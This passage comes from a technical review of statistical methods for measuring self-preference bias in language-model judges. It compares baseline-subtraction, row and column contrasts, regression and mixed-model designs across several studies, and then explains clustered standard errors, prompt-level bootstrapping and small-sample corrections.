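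The baseline can change the direction of a result. Qwen3-235B-Thinking picked its own response twice in 47.6% of pairs. That would suggest a slight bias against itself if the baseline were 50%, but it is 12.4 points above the model's actual baseline. Across the 20 models, the bias ranged from +0.307 (95% interval 0.259 to 0.350) for Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat to −0.229 (−0.270 to −0.183) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with intervals that allow for clustering by prompt. Eight judges significantly favoured their own responses, nine significantly favoured other models' responses, and three showed no significant bias.

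Subtracting the baseline doesn't remove a judge's general preferences for length or style, although the researchers argue that it does. The baseline is half the consistency rate, whatever the judge prefers. Suppose a judge always picks the longer response and always writes the longest one. It picks its own response in every pair and has a baseline of 50%, so the design measures a bias of 50 points, even though authorship played no part. A proxy response of the same length would show this, because the judge would pick the proxy just as often.

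The subtraction also assumes that the judge is equally consistent in both sets of pairs. An unbiased judge that is consistent on 90% of the pairs containing its own response picks that response twice in 45% of them. If it is consistent on only 70% of the other pairs, its baseline is 35%, and it appears biased by 10 points. An analyst could avoid this by using only the pairs that contain the judge's response and comparing how often it picks its own response twice with how often it picks the other one twice.

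Whether the pairs are equal in quality depends on how accurately the two outside models score them. Their scores for the same response differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the 0.25 threshold. When responses from a strong and a weak model receive the same noisy score, the strong model's response is more likely to have been underrated, so some real difference in quality remains. LongCat's bias stayed between 0.27 and 0.34 at every threshold from exact equality to 0.75, but this does not rule out the problem, because changing the threshold does not remove the noise in the scores.

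In a more informative check, three human experts grouped 1,000 responses by quality, mostly ones with very similar scores. Their groups agreed with the automatic classification of pairs as equal or unequal 79.8% of the time. That is good agreement on hard cases, but some pairs may still be mismatched.

Some of the published figures also conflict. Qwen3-235B-Thinking has an overall bias of 12.4 points, but its bias is 34, 47 and 54 points on the three main types of task, which cover 86 of the 100 instructions. The other 14 instructions could hardly bring the overall figure down that far.

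### Rows and columns

An analyst can avoid having to match responses on quality by having several judges assess the same responses. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) did this in *Who Judges Matters* with four model families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. One judge from each family compared responses from every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge saw its own answers, so the experiment tests whether judges prefer answers from their own family, not strict self-preference, although the algebra is the same for both.

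Let $P(j, c)$ be the average share of the vote that judge $j$ gives to candidate family $c$. On each prompt a judge has six pairs and one vote to divide in each. Every family appears in three of the six pairs, so a judge's four shares add up to $6/3 = 2$ and always average 0.5. That allows a simple decomposition:

$$P(j, c) = 0.5 + b_c + g_{jc}.$$

Here $b_c$ is the strength of candidate family $c$, averaged over all four judges, and $g_{jc}$ is the extra support that judge $j$ gives it. Both sum to zero across candidates, and $g_{jc}$ also sums to zero across judges. In a table of the shares with a row for each judge and a column for each candidate, family preference appears as positive values of $g$ on the diagonal.

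The obvious measure stays within one row and compares a judge's support for its own family $f$ with its support for the other three. Those three shares add up to $2 - P(f, f)$, so

$$\text{row}_f = P(f, f) - \frac{2 - P(f, f)}{3} = \frac{4}{3}\big(P(f, f) - 0.5\big) = \frac{4}{3}(b_f + g_{ff}).$$

The row contrast is therefore the 50% null again, multiplied by 4/3, and it makes judges from strong families look biased.

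The column contrast keeps the candidate family fixed and changes the judge. It subtracts the average support that the other three judges give to family $f$:

$$\text{col}_f = P(f, f) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j \neq f} P(j, f) = g_{ff} - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j \neq f} g_{jf} = \frac{4}{3}g_{ff}.$$

The strength $b_f$ cancels because it is the same in every cell of the column. The final step follows because the four values of $g$ in a column sum to zero, so the other three sum to $-g_{ff}$.

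| Family | Support from own judge | Support from other judges | Row contrast | Column contrast | Null mean of row contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0 | 54.4 | +16.0 | +7.6 | +8.4 |
| Llama | 54.2 | 50.9 | +5.6 | +3.4 | +2.3 |
| Gemma | 54.3 | 45.9 | +5.7 | +8.4 | −2.6 |
| Yi | 49.7 | 42.1 | −0.4 | +7.6 | −8.0 |

*Family preference in percent and percentage points, from the data of* Awuni and colleagues*. The row contrasts for Llama and Gemma follow from the first column.*

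Qwen is strongly biased and Yi is unbiased when judged by the rows, but the two have the same bias when judged by the columns. The row contrasts had a correlation of 0.95 with each family's ability, which Awuni and colleagues estimated from wins and losses with a Bradley–Terry model. The algebra explains this correlation, which would be weak evidence alone because it covers only four families.

The last column of the table shows why a permutation test does not fix the row contrast. The test shuffles the judges' names within each prompt, which removes any link between a judge and its family but leaves the families' strength unchanged. After shuffling, the judge labeled "Qwen" supports Qwen at the average judge's rate, $0.5 + b_f$, and its row contrast averages $\frac{4}{3}b_f$, or 8.4 points. An analyst who compared Qwen's 16.0 points with zero would therefore be testing whether Qwen writes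 good answers. Subtracting the correct null mean gives 7.6 points, the same as the column contrast.

The error affects only the estimates for individual families. The families' strengths add up to zero, so the average of the four contrasts is 6.7 points whether the analyst uses rows or columns (95% interval 5.3 to 8.4). A rerun with smaller judges at higher numerical precision gave 6.6. The average depends more on which judges are included, since it fell to 3.7 points without the Qwen judge. Each pair on which a judge reversed its choice also counts as half a vote for each side, which probably lowers the estimate.

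Awuni and colleagues then checked whether differences in quality could explain the lift. Two people labelled 400 pairs without knowing which models had written the answers, and agreed on 266 of them. On the 248 of these with votes from all four judges, the same-family coefficient in a logistic regression was 0.370 without the human verdict and 0.382 with it. This looks reassuring, but it could hardly have turned out differently. For every answer, good or bad, exactly one of the four judges belongs to the family that wrote it. Quality and family membership are therefore unrelated by design, and no measure of quality can explain the coefficient away. (A slight rise is normal when a logistic regression gains a useful predictor.)

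As with ranks, the design cannot rule out a difference in taste. The most direct evidence on this comes from familiarity, measured by the probability a judge gave to the tokens in an answer. This was typically about 0.50 for answers from the judge's own family and 0.25 for answers from other families. When the regression included this measure, the same-family coefficient fell from 0.299 to 0.116. Familiarity may cause higher ratings, or shared training may cause both the familiarity and the higher ratings.

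Psychologists who study how people rate themselves faced the same choice between rows and columns. In *Conceptualizing and Assessing Self-Enhancement Bias*, Kwan, John and colleagues use "social comparison" for comparing a person's self-ratings with their ratings of others, and "self-insight" for comparing the self-ratings with others' ratings of that person.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* applies the column contrast to ranks. On average, its eight judges placed their own medical answers 1.22 positions higher than the other judges placed them, with a 95% interval from 1.18 to 1.26. The gap was 1.26 when judges ranked 100 of the questions without a list of criteria, so the criteria were not the cause.

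In any such panel, one judge's self-preference distorts the results of the others. A judge that moves its own answer up by $d$ positions pushes the other seven answers down by $d/7$ on average. The outside judges therefore rank every answer slightly too low, so a fair judge seems to favour itself. If the eight judges displaced their competitors evenly, this effect would add about 0.17 positions to a fair judge's result. That is small compared with 1.22, but about half of the +0.32 reported for the smaller Qwen model.

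### Judges that cannot tell good from bad

The column contrast has a more serious weakness. It subtracts other judges' votes for a model from the model's votes for itself, so it is the gold-label null with the other judges as the gold standard. A judge that votes at random therefore causes the same problem as it does under the gold-label null.

The other three judges gave Yi 42.1% of the vote. A Yi judge voting at random would have given it 50%, a lift of 7.9 points, and the real Yi judge gave it 49.7%, a lift of 7.6. The Yi judge may have a real preference for Yi's answers that offsets their weakness, or it may respond only weakly to quality. The decomposition cannot distinguish these two explanations because it assumes that every judge responds equally strongly to quality, so $g$ includes any difference in responsiveness. Random voting cannot explain Qwen's lift, because it would have given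 Qwen less support than the other judges did.

One remedy is to screen the judges first. Awuni and colleagues dropped a fifth model, Falcon 40B, which declared a tie in 88.5% of its judgments, while the others averaged 3.4%. They set the exclusion criteria before calculating any family preference, so they could not choose the exclusion to suit the result.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* uses an explicit test of competence. Each judge compared 100 pairs of responses whose scores differed by at least 2.5 points, and had to pick the better one at least 80% of the time. Thirteen of the 20 models passed. Llama-3.2-3B scored 51%. Its measured bias was almost exactly zero, but this doesn't show that it was impartial. It kept the same choice in only about 1% of the baseline pairs when the order of the responses was swapped, so its votes followed the order and contained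 almost no information about what it preferred.

With 100 pairs, the standard error is about 4 points, so the 80% threshold can't reliably separate Gemma-3-12B, which the study classes as incompetent at 78%, from Gemma-3-27B, which it classes as competent at 81%. GLM-4.5-Air scored 52% on the clear pairs, no better than guessing, but its baseline implies that it kept the same choice in 83% of the nearly equal pairs. A judge choosing at random would do so in 50%. GLM-4.5-Air must have had stable preferences unrelated to the outside models' scores, unless one of the two tests went wrong.

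A test of a judge's competence should use only other models' responses. If it includes the judge's own, a strongly biased judge may fail because of its bias and be excluded, even though the study is meant to detect such judges.

### A regression on human scores

Spiliopoulou and colleagues handle differences between judges with a regression instead of a screen. Nine models answered 596 prompts, and the same nine then scored all 5,364 answers on six dimensions, such as completeness and faithfulness. Three trained people also scored each answer, and their average serves as the measure of quality. For judge $j$ scoring an answer by model $m$ on dimension $d$, the regression is

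$$\text{score} = \alpha + \delta_j + \beta_j S + \gamma_j\,[m = j] + \lambda_F\,[m \text{ in } j\text{'s family}] + \eta_d + \varepsilon.$$

$S$ is the human score, and each pair of square brackets equals 1 when the condition inside is true and 0 otherwise. The coefficients have these meanings:

- $\alpha$ is the general level of the scores.
- $\delta_j$ is the judge's leniency, which raises or lowers everything it scores.
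- $\beta_j$ is the judge's sensitivity to quality: how far its score rises when the human score rises by one unit.
- $\gamma_j$ is self-preference, the extra score for the judge's own answers at the same human score.
- $\lambda_F$ is the extra score for answers by other models in the judge's family. The judge's own answers are excluded, so that the two kinds of bias stay apart.
- $\eta_d$ allows scores to be higher on some dimensions than on others.
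- $\varepsilon$ is everything else.

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a self-preference of 0.25, and the other terms are zero. If people score two answers 0.5 each, the judge gives another model's answer $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.40$ and its own $0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65$. The null hypothesis is that there is no self-preference, $\gamma_j = 0$. A strict judge satisfies it because $\delta_j$ absorbs the strictness. A judge that gives everything the same score also satisfies it, because its $\beta_j$ is zero and it treats its own answers like the rest. The column contrast would give misleading results for both judges if applied to raw scores.

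GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the human scores justified. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference. Llama 3 8B was biased against itself, mostly because it marked its own answers down for faithfulness although people saw little difference between the models. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models in their families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Spiliopoulou and colleagues used 90% intervals, so an unbiased judge has a one in ten chance of a significant result.

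The effects were small in absolute terms. Most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0 after rescaling, and the self-preference was around 0.02. But GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also differed by only about 0.02, so a bias of this size could decide which of them ranks higher.

How far to trust these estimates depends on the human scores. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance, averaged only 0.28 across the six dimensions. All three people gave the same score 81% of the time, but largely because most answers earned high marks. Noise in $S$ pulls the estimated $\beta_j$ towards zero, so the regression corrects for only part of the difference in quality. If a share $r$ of the variation in human scores within each group is real and the rest is noise, the uncorrected part adds

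$$(1 - r)\,\beta_j\,(\bar{Q}_{\text{own}} - \bar{Q}_{\text{other}})$$

to the apparent self-preference, where $\bar{Q}$ is average true quality. With $r = 0.5$, a true sensitivity of 0.8 and own answers that are better by 0.05, this comes to 0.02, as large as the effects in the study. Strong models would look biased towards themselves and weak ones against themselves, which is close to what the study found for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 8B.

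GPT-3.5 Turbo does not fit this pattern, because it is one of the weaker models but still favoured itself. The robustness checks also suggest that noise is not the full explanation. When the team removed the weakest models' answers, which narrows the differences in quality, the estimates shrank slightly but stayed significant for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Replacing the human scores with scores from models outside the tested families gave similar results.

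The regression also assumes that people and judges share the same tastes apart from self-preference. If a judge likes a certain format more than people do, and writes in that format, the regression includes the difference in $\gamma_j$. The team tested for this by adding length to the regression, which hardly changed the results. They had no comparable measure of style.

### Blind ratings and judge-specific effects

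Chae and colleagues tried to remove style from the material instead of adjusting for it. Their ten models chose story ingredients from a fixed list, so the sentences judges read were worded the same whichever model chose them. A simple classifier that compared each selection with the most similar ones could still identify the model that made it 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

The team analysed the 9,000 blind ratings, three by each judge for every selection, with a mixed model, a regression that treats some effects as random draws from a population:

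$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \beta_S\,[\text{own selection}] + \text{judge} + \text{source model} + \text{selection} + \varepsilon.$$

The judge term accounts for each judge's leniency, the source-model term for the quality of each model's choices, and the selection term for repeated ratings of the same selection. The null hypothesis is $\beta_S = 0$.

With all ten judges, $\beta_S$ was +0.181 on the seven-point scale, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.23. Without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, it was +0.003, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.06. Chae and colleagues excluded these two because they barely distinguished between selections. On every criterion, at least 81% of their ratings fell on two adjacent scores.

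Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 could strongly affect the self-preference estimate even though one scored its own selections only 0.04 points higher than other models' selections and the other 0.08 points lower. The published averages imply that the other eight judges rated these two models' selections about one point below the rest. The mixed model assumes that every judge marks a weak selection down by the same amount, but these two gave nearly everything a similar high score, including their own weak selections. The missing deduction appears as self-preference because the model has no counterpart to $\beta_j$ that would let sensitivity to quality vary between judges.

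Adjusting for quality did not change the ten-judge average. The raw gaps between each judge's scores for its own selections and for everyone else's also average 0.18. As in the matrix of families, when every model judges every other, differences in strength cancel out of the overall average, and only uneven sensitivity or real self-preference can move it from zero.

Excluding Llama and Mistral as judges is reasonable if they scored other models' weak selections as generously as their own, but if they scored the others lower, the exclusion removed real self-preference. Because both models made weak selections, each could serve as the other's proxy. Comparing Llama's scores for its own selections with its scores for Mistral's would help show which happened.

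Because the result depended so heavily on the exclusion, Chae and colleagues refitted the model to all ten judges and let each judge have its own self-preference. The average remained +0.181, but its interval widened to −0.08 to 0.44 (p = 0.173). The judge-specific effects had a standard deviation of 0.41, which gives the average a standard error of $0.41/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.13$. The interval is wider because the second model treats the ten judges as a small sample of possible judges, whereas the first treated 9,000 ratings as evidence about a single shared effect.

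The refit does not rule out self-preference. Its interval for the average includes both zero and 0.4 points, and the refit suggests that individual judges differ widely. A mean of 0.18 with a standard deviation of 0.41 would put about two thirds of judges between −0.23 and +0.59. The estimate of +0.003 is also an average, so judges that favour themselves could cancel out judges that do the opposite.

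### The same selection under two labels

In the label experiment by Chae and colleagues, the "own" label raised a selection's average score by 0.43 points compared with the "other" label. The judge had rated the selections almost equally when it did not know their source. Half were its own and half were by other models, so half of the labels were false. The experiment collected 4,800 ratings, using 40 matched pairs for each of ten judges and three repetitions.

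The mixed model now has terms for the label, the true source and their interaction. The interaction term would show whether the label has a different effect on a judge's own selections. The true source made a difference of 0.02 points (p = 0.69), and the interaction was −0.01 (p = 0.82).

This pair holds more constant than any other in this section, because style, difficulty and familiarity cancel along with quality. The analyst doesn't need gold labels, a proxy, human scores or an assumption about how judges respond to quality. Because the researchers assigned the labels, a difference between the two scores must come from the label or chance variation between runs.

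However, this experiment tests a different claim from the studies of unlabelled work. A judge could favour its own style without any label, or follow labels without being able to recognise its own work.

The near-zero effect of the true source does not show that the judge scored its own selections fairly, because the researchers matched selections on the judge's own blind scores. If a judge inflated its own selections by half a point, a self-made selection rated 5 should have been rated 4.5, but the matching would still pair it with another model's selection rated 5. The true source would then appear to make no difference despite the inflation. Chae and colleagues rightly use this estimate only to check that the matching worked.

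The label effect also appeared in a follow-up that used research proposals instead of story ingredients. The same models wrote 90 proposals, another model rewrote them in a uniform style, and the original models then judged them. Labeling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale and its novelty score by 0.24, but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12. The label's effect therefore appears to depend on the criterion being scored.

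In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, revealing who wrote the answers had the opposite effect, reducing the average bias by 0.09 positions (95% interval 0.04 to 0.15). But the manipulation was different, because that study showed the names of all eight models, and a name works as an "own" label only if the judge can identify it as its own. The outside judges saw the names too, so if a famous name helped an answer equally with every judge, the column contrast would cancel the effect.

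### How the designs can disagree

The results appear to conflict, partly because the studies tested different models on different tasks. Chae and colleagues found no clear self-preference in blind ratings, while *The Judge Is Not Impartial* found it in all eight judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the judge most biased against itself in the test with equal-quality pairs, yet Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured itself. But the designs would also give different results for the same judge, as four hypothetical judges show.

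| Imaginary judge | Equal-quality pairs | Column contrast | Regression on human scores | Own and other labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes a certain style and writes in it | Positive | Positive | Positive | Zero |
| Favours whatever is labelled as its own | Zero | Zero | Zero | Positive |
| Scores all work harshly | Zero | Zero for votes and ranks, negative for scores | Zero | Zero |
| Ignores quality and writes weak answers | Zero | Positive | Zero | Zero |

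*The bias that each design would report on average, if the other judges and the human raters do not share the first judge's taste and nobody reveals authorship except in the label experiment.*

The judge in the first row would also score zero on blind selections of story ingredients, because they contain no writing style for it to favor. The blind result of Chae and colleagues is therefore compatible with strong self-preference in ordinary text, provided that the preference is for style. The medical answers differed in length, format and wording, all of which could have influenced their judges.

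The result also depends on the benchmark for quality. The test with equal-quality pairs uses two models, from OpenAI and Google, to decide which responses are equally good. If those two rate Claude's responses higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5 does, they will pair them with responses that Sonnet rates as better, and Sonnet will seem to underrate itself. Human raters or a different panel might pair the same responses differently. A negative result for one Claude model and a positive result for another can therefore both be correct when the benchmarks differ.

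## Computing the standard error of a bias estimate

The paired standard error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by $\sqrt{n}$. This formula is correct only if the $n$ differences are independent. In studies of judge bias they often aren't, because researchers collect several judgments on each prompt. The standard error is then usually too small, which overstates the strength of the evidence.

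### Where independence fails

Votes are most often correlated because they share a response. Suppose a study compares a judge's answer to one question with the answers of seven other models. If the judge's answer contains a mistake that the judge treats as correct, all seven votes become more likely to favor that answer, so they provide much less information than votes on seven different questions.

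The matched-proxy tests of Roytburg and colleagues have this problem because they treat each loss as an independent example. Qwen2.5-32B's 873 losses on AlpacaEval came from at most 500 prompts. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B's 20 losses may come from far fewer than 20 problems. If they came from ten, with two identical differences on each, the standard error would rise from about 5 points to about 7. The $t$ statistic would fall from 4.0 to 2.8, and the one-sided p-value would rise from 0.0004 to about 0.01, which is still evidence of self-preference but much weaker.

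Repeated calls cause the same difficulty. Asking a judge about one pair of responses 20 times shows how much its verdict varies between runs, but not how it would judge other questions. Some published intervals include only this variation. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, advises readers to treat these intervals as lower bounds on the uncertainty.

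Questions can also be near-copies of each other. MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, contains each problem in ten languages. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) asked each question in six paraphrases and counted the six as one independent unit. Statisticians call such a group of related judgments a cluster.

### The clustered formula on three prompts

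Let $d_{ic}$ be paired difference $i$ on prompt $c$, and let $\bar{d}$ be the average of all $n$ differences. The clustered standard error that Miller gives for paired comparisons can be written as

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_i (d_{ic} - \bar{d})\Big)^2}.$$

The analyst adds up the deviations within each prompt and then squares each sum, so deviations with opposite signs cancel and those with the same sign accumulate. The formula assumes that prompts are independent of each other, but it allows any correlation within a prompt.

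Suppose a judge compares its own answer and a proxy's answer with two reference responses on each of three prompts, giving six paired differences that average 0.10.

| Prompt | Differences | Deviations from 0.10 | Sum | Sum squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40, 0.20 | 0.30, 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.10, 0.10 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.20, 0.00 | −0.30, −0.10 | −0.40 | 0.16 |

The last column adds up to 0.32, so the clustered standard error is $\sqrt{0.32}/6 = 0.094$. Squaring the six deviations separately and adding the squares gives 0.20, so the naive standard error is $\sqrt{0.20}/6 = 0.075$, and the clustered one is 26% larger.

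The clustered standard error can also be smaller. If the same six numbers were grouped differently, with 0.40 and −0.20 on prompt A and 0.20 and 0.00 on prompt C, the deviations from the mean would sum to zero within every prompt, and the clustered standard error would be zero. This result isn't credible. It shows that the formula is unreliable with three clusters, a problem that needs its own remedy.

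### How large the correction is in practice

Miller computed naive and clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on MGSM, and on DROP and RACE-H, which both ask several questions about each reading passage. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one on DROP, 1.88 times on MGSM and 1.10 times on RACE-H.

The difference depends on how many judgments share a cluster and how similar they are. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains both through the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance. With $m$ judgments in every cluster, it is approximately

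$$1 + (m - 1)\rho,$$

where $\rho$ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. The standard error grows by the square root of the design effect. Dividing the number of judgments by the design effect gives the number of independent judgments that would be equally informative.

*Who Gets Named* (2026), which studied when language models name individual people, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The intraclass correlation was 0.258, which gives a design effect of 5.90.

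| Dataset | Judgments or questions | Clusters | Ratio of standard errors | Equivalent independent number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |
| *Who Gets Named* | 2,400 | 120 | 2.43 | 407 |

*Effect of clustering on single scores. The last column divides the number of judgments or questions by the square of the ratio.*

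Later measurements include more extreme cases. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, generates about 45 questions from each rule, and its intraclass correlation averages 0.896. Correcting for this correlation widens a typical 95% interval from ±1.2 to ±7.5 points. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) tested intervals on GSM-Symbolic, a set of math problems made from templates. When the sample contained one question from each of 100 templates, the ordinary interval covered the right value 99% of the time. With ten questions from each of ten templates, coverage fell to 54%, although the interval's width barely changed.

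All these figures describe single scores. A paired difference may need a smaller correction, because pairing already removes much of the effect of a hard passage. The correction for a bias estimate depends on whether the bias itself varies from prompt to prompt.

The analyst should also measure the correlation between repeated calls separately for different kinds of example. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) does this for correct and incorrect responses. Pooling them makes an accurate judge's calls look highly correlated because the judge accepts the correct responses and rejects the incorrect ones. In a study of self-preference, pooling a judge's wins and losses would have the same effect.

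### Resampling whole prompts

The bootstrap from the earlier discussion of paired tests needs one change for clustered data: the analyst resamples prompts instead of judgments.

1. Group all the judgments on each prompt, including every reference response, presentation order and repeated call, and both halves of each pair.
2. From the $G$ prompts, draw $G$ with replacement. A prompt that comes up twice counts twice, with all its judgments.
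3. Recompute the whole estimate on this new sample, including any rates or ratios that go into it.
4. Repeat this thousands of times, and take the standard error and interval from the results as before.

On the three-prompt example, this gives 0.094, the same as the clustered formula. It also works for the difference between two rates with different denominators, which has no simple list of paired differences. The analyst should not also resample judgments within each drawn prompt, because that counts part of their variation twice.

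Prompts with more judgments have more influence on a pooled estimate. Averaging within each prompt first gives all prompts equal weight, which may change both the estimate and its standard error. The analyst should choose between pooling and averaging within prompts before seeing the data.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* provides a test case. LongCat-Flash-Chat's self-choice rate of 74.1% came from 1,311 pairs of responses, and its baseline of 43.4% from 890. The formula for two independent proportions gives

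$$\sqrt{\frac{0.741 \times 0.259}{1311} + \frac{0.434 \times 0.566}{890}} = 0.021.$$

This treats all 2,201 pairs as independent, although they come from only 100 prompts. The researchers' bootstrap over prompts gave a 95% interval from 0.259 to 0.350. Dividing its width by 3.92, the number of standard errors that a 95% interval spans, gives a standard error of 0.023, which is only about 13% larger than the one that assumes independence. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the corresponding standard errors are 0.021 and 0.022.

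Each prompt has about 13 comparisons of LongCat's own response and nine baseline pairs. If both groups had an intraclass correlation of 0.258, as in *Who Gets Named*, the standard error would be about 0.038 and the gap would be much wider.

The gap is small partly because the baseline contributes 65% of the variance in the naive calculation. Baseline pairs from the same prompt should be only weakly correlated, because the baseline depends mainly on how consistent the judge is, not on which response it prefers.

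Subtracting the baseline may also make the estimate more precise. A prompt on which the judge often reverses its choice lowers both rates, so part of its effect cancels in the difference. Ignoring the shared prompts makes the two-proportion formula's standard error too large, although the formula also ignores clustering, which has the opposite effect. *Who Gets Named* similarly reports that when every model answers every prompt, grouping by prompt makes comparisons between models more precise, and that inflating their standard errors by the design effect would be a mistake.

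If the baseline pairs were independent and nothing cancelled, an intraclass correlation of only 0.07 among LongCat's own comparisons would explain the whole gap. The true correlation may be higher, with the cancellation hiding part of its effect. The published figures are consistent with both explanations, so the small gap here does not justify skipping the correction in another study.

### Regression and mixed models

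Miller derives the clustered formula from a regression that contains only a constant. The same method, known as cluster-robust standard errors, works when the regression also adjusts for response length or human scores. Clustering changes the standard errors but not the coefficients. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) used it when studying how models rate fictional people in short descriptions. The researchers sampled 200 ratings of each description from a model's output probabilities, so they clustered the errors by description. Otherwise they could have made the standard errors as small as they liked by sampling more ratings.

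A mixed model describes the correlation explicitly. In the simplest version, each prompt shifts all of its judgments by the same random amount. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out that this makes the correlation the same for every pair of judgments on a prompt, and the same across prompts. Real data may not fit that pattern. For example, two reference models from the same family may produce nearly identical comparisons while a third produces a very different one. The clustered formula takes the correlations from the data, so if the two methods clearly disagree, that suggests the mixed model's assumption is wrong.

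A random intercept for each prompt is also not enough if self-preference varies between prompts, because an amount that raises both halves of a pair cancels in their difference. The model needs a random slope too, which lets each prompt have its own self-preference. Without one, it may treat a bias that appears on a few prompts as if every judgment supported it.

The clustered formula or the bootstrap is enough for an average bias over many prompts. A mixed model is more useful when the analyst wants to know how much the bias differs between prompts or judges.

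### When the judges are a sample too

A standard error that treats only the prompts as a sample supports a claim about one judge, used with one set of instructions. Adding prompts does not make it a claim about language-model judges in general. With $N$ prompts, $V$ wordings of the instructions and $M$ judges, the variance of an average is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}{M},$$

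plus terms for their interactions. If a study uses one judge and one wording, the last two terms remain however large $N$ becomes.

Messing demonstrated the problem on votes on Chatbot Arena matches, where the target was the average verdict of three judges under five wordings. Intervals based on one judge and one wording worked reasonably well with 100 matches. With 2,000 matches, nominal 95% intervals covered the target only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the verdict of that one judge and wording. In Messing's applications to safety ratings and political ideology, naive standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

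In the safety data, differences between the three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and differences in wording for less than 0.5%. The relevant quantity for a study of bias is how much the *bias* varies between judges, which can be a different amount. When Chae and colleagues let self-preference vary between judges, its standard deviation was 0.41 to 0.63 points, depending on the criterion.

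If both prompts and judges are samples, the analyst can cluster the errors both ways:

$$\text{Var} = \text{Var}_{\text{by prompt}} + \text{Var}_{\text{by judge}} - \text{Var}_{\text{by prompt and judge}}.$$

The last term removes the overlap between the first two. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) applied two-way clustering to a model's answers to 116 survey questions, given under up to 2,700 fictional biographies. The large effects remained significant, but several small effects of race and age did not.

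Judges trained by the same company also form clusters. *JudgeSense* (2026), which measures how much judges' verdicts depend on the wording of their instructions, tested 25 models from eight companies, including seven models from one company, and clustered the errors by company. According to *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine leading judges together provide about as much information as two independent ones. A majority vote of three models is therefore a less reliable gold label than a majority of three independent votes would be.

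### Too few clusters or examples

The clustered formula underestimates the standard error when there are few clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites about 50 clusters as a common minimum. It reports that with 11 to 20 models as the clusters, tests designed to have a 5% false-positive rate have an actual rate of 8% to 12%.

A standard remedy multiplies the variance by $G/(G - 1)$, where $G$ is the number of clusters, and replaces the normal distribution with a t distribution with $G - 1$ degrees of freedom. *JudgeSense* does this with its eight companies as clusters, so its 95% intervals extend 2.36 standard errors either way instead of 1.96. In the three-prompt example, the standard error rises from 0.094 to 0.115, and the 95% interval extends 4.30 standard errors either way, from −0.40 to 0.60. The data therefore provide almost no information about the bias.

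The bootstrap would miss this because the three prompts average 0.30, 0.10 and −0.10, and no resample can average outside that range. The bootstrap's 95% interval is −0.10 to 0.30, less than half as wide.

When every prompt has the same number of judgments, the analyst can get the corrected result more easily by averaging the differences on each prompt and running an ordinary paired t-test on the averages. This is a sensible default for small studies, and it makes clear that the sample size is the number of prompts.

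With yes-or-no votes, the ordinary paired interval can also be too narrow in small samples. Suppose a judge votes on 20 questions. It votes only for its own answer on four, never votes only for the proxy's, and treats both alike on the other 16. The difference is 20 points, and the ordinary paired interval of 2.5 to 37.5 points excludes zero, but the exact sign test on the 4–0 split gives a two-sided p-value of 0.125. Because the sample contains no votes for the proxy's answer alone, the interval is calculated as if the judge would never cast one.

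For such data, Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval, which adds one imaginary question to each count before computing the difference. The counts become 5 and 1 out of 22, and the interval runs from −2.3 to 38.6 points. It includes zero, which agrees with the exact test. Arawjo's software package, *evalstats*, reports no statistics for samples smaller than 15.

### Errors in model-made gold labels

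So far, the standard error has covered the choice of prompts and judges. Resampling prompts also accounts for gold-label errors that vary randomly from one prompt to the next. But if the labels systematically favour one model's responses, every resample contains the same error, and a larger study reduces the standard error without correcting the estimate.

Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of human labels to correct a large set of model labels. Let $G$ be the model's label, which is 1 if the judge's response is better and 0 otherwise, and let $H$ be the human label. The corrected win rate is

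$$\widehat{\text{Acc}} = \bar{G}_{\text{all}} + \overline{(H - G)}_{\text{labelled}}.$$

The first term is the win rate under the model labels, and the second is the average error of those labels on the examples that people also labelled. The standard error includes the uncertainty of both terms, and the uncertainty of the second depends on the number of human labels.

In the check by Chen and colleagues, the correction would lower the judge's win rate on 100 human-labelled instructions from 66% to 63%, which would raise its measured bias by 3 points. But the corrected win rate would have a standard error of at least 5 points however many model labels the team collected, compared with 4.8 points from the 100 human labels alone.

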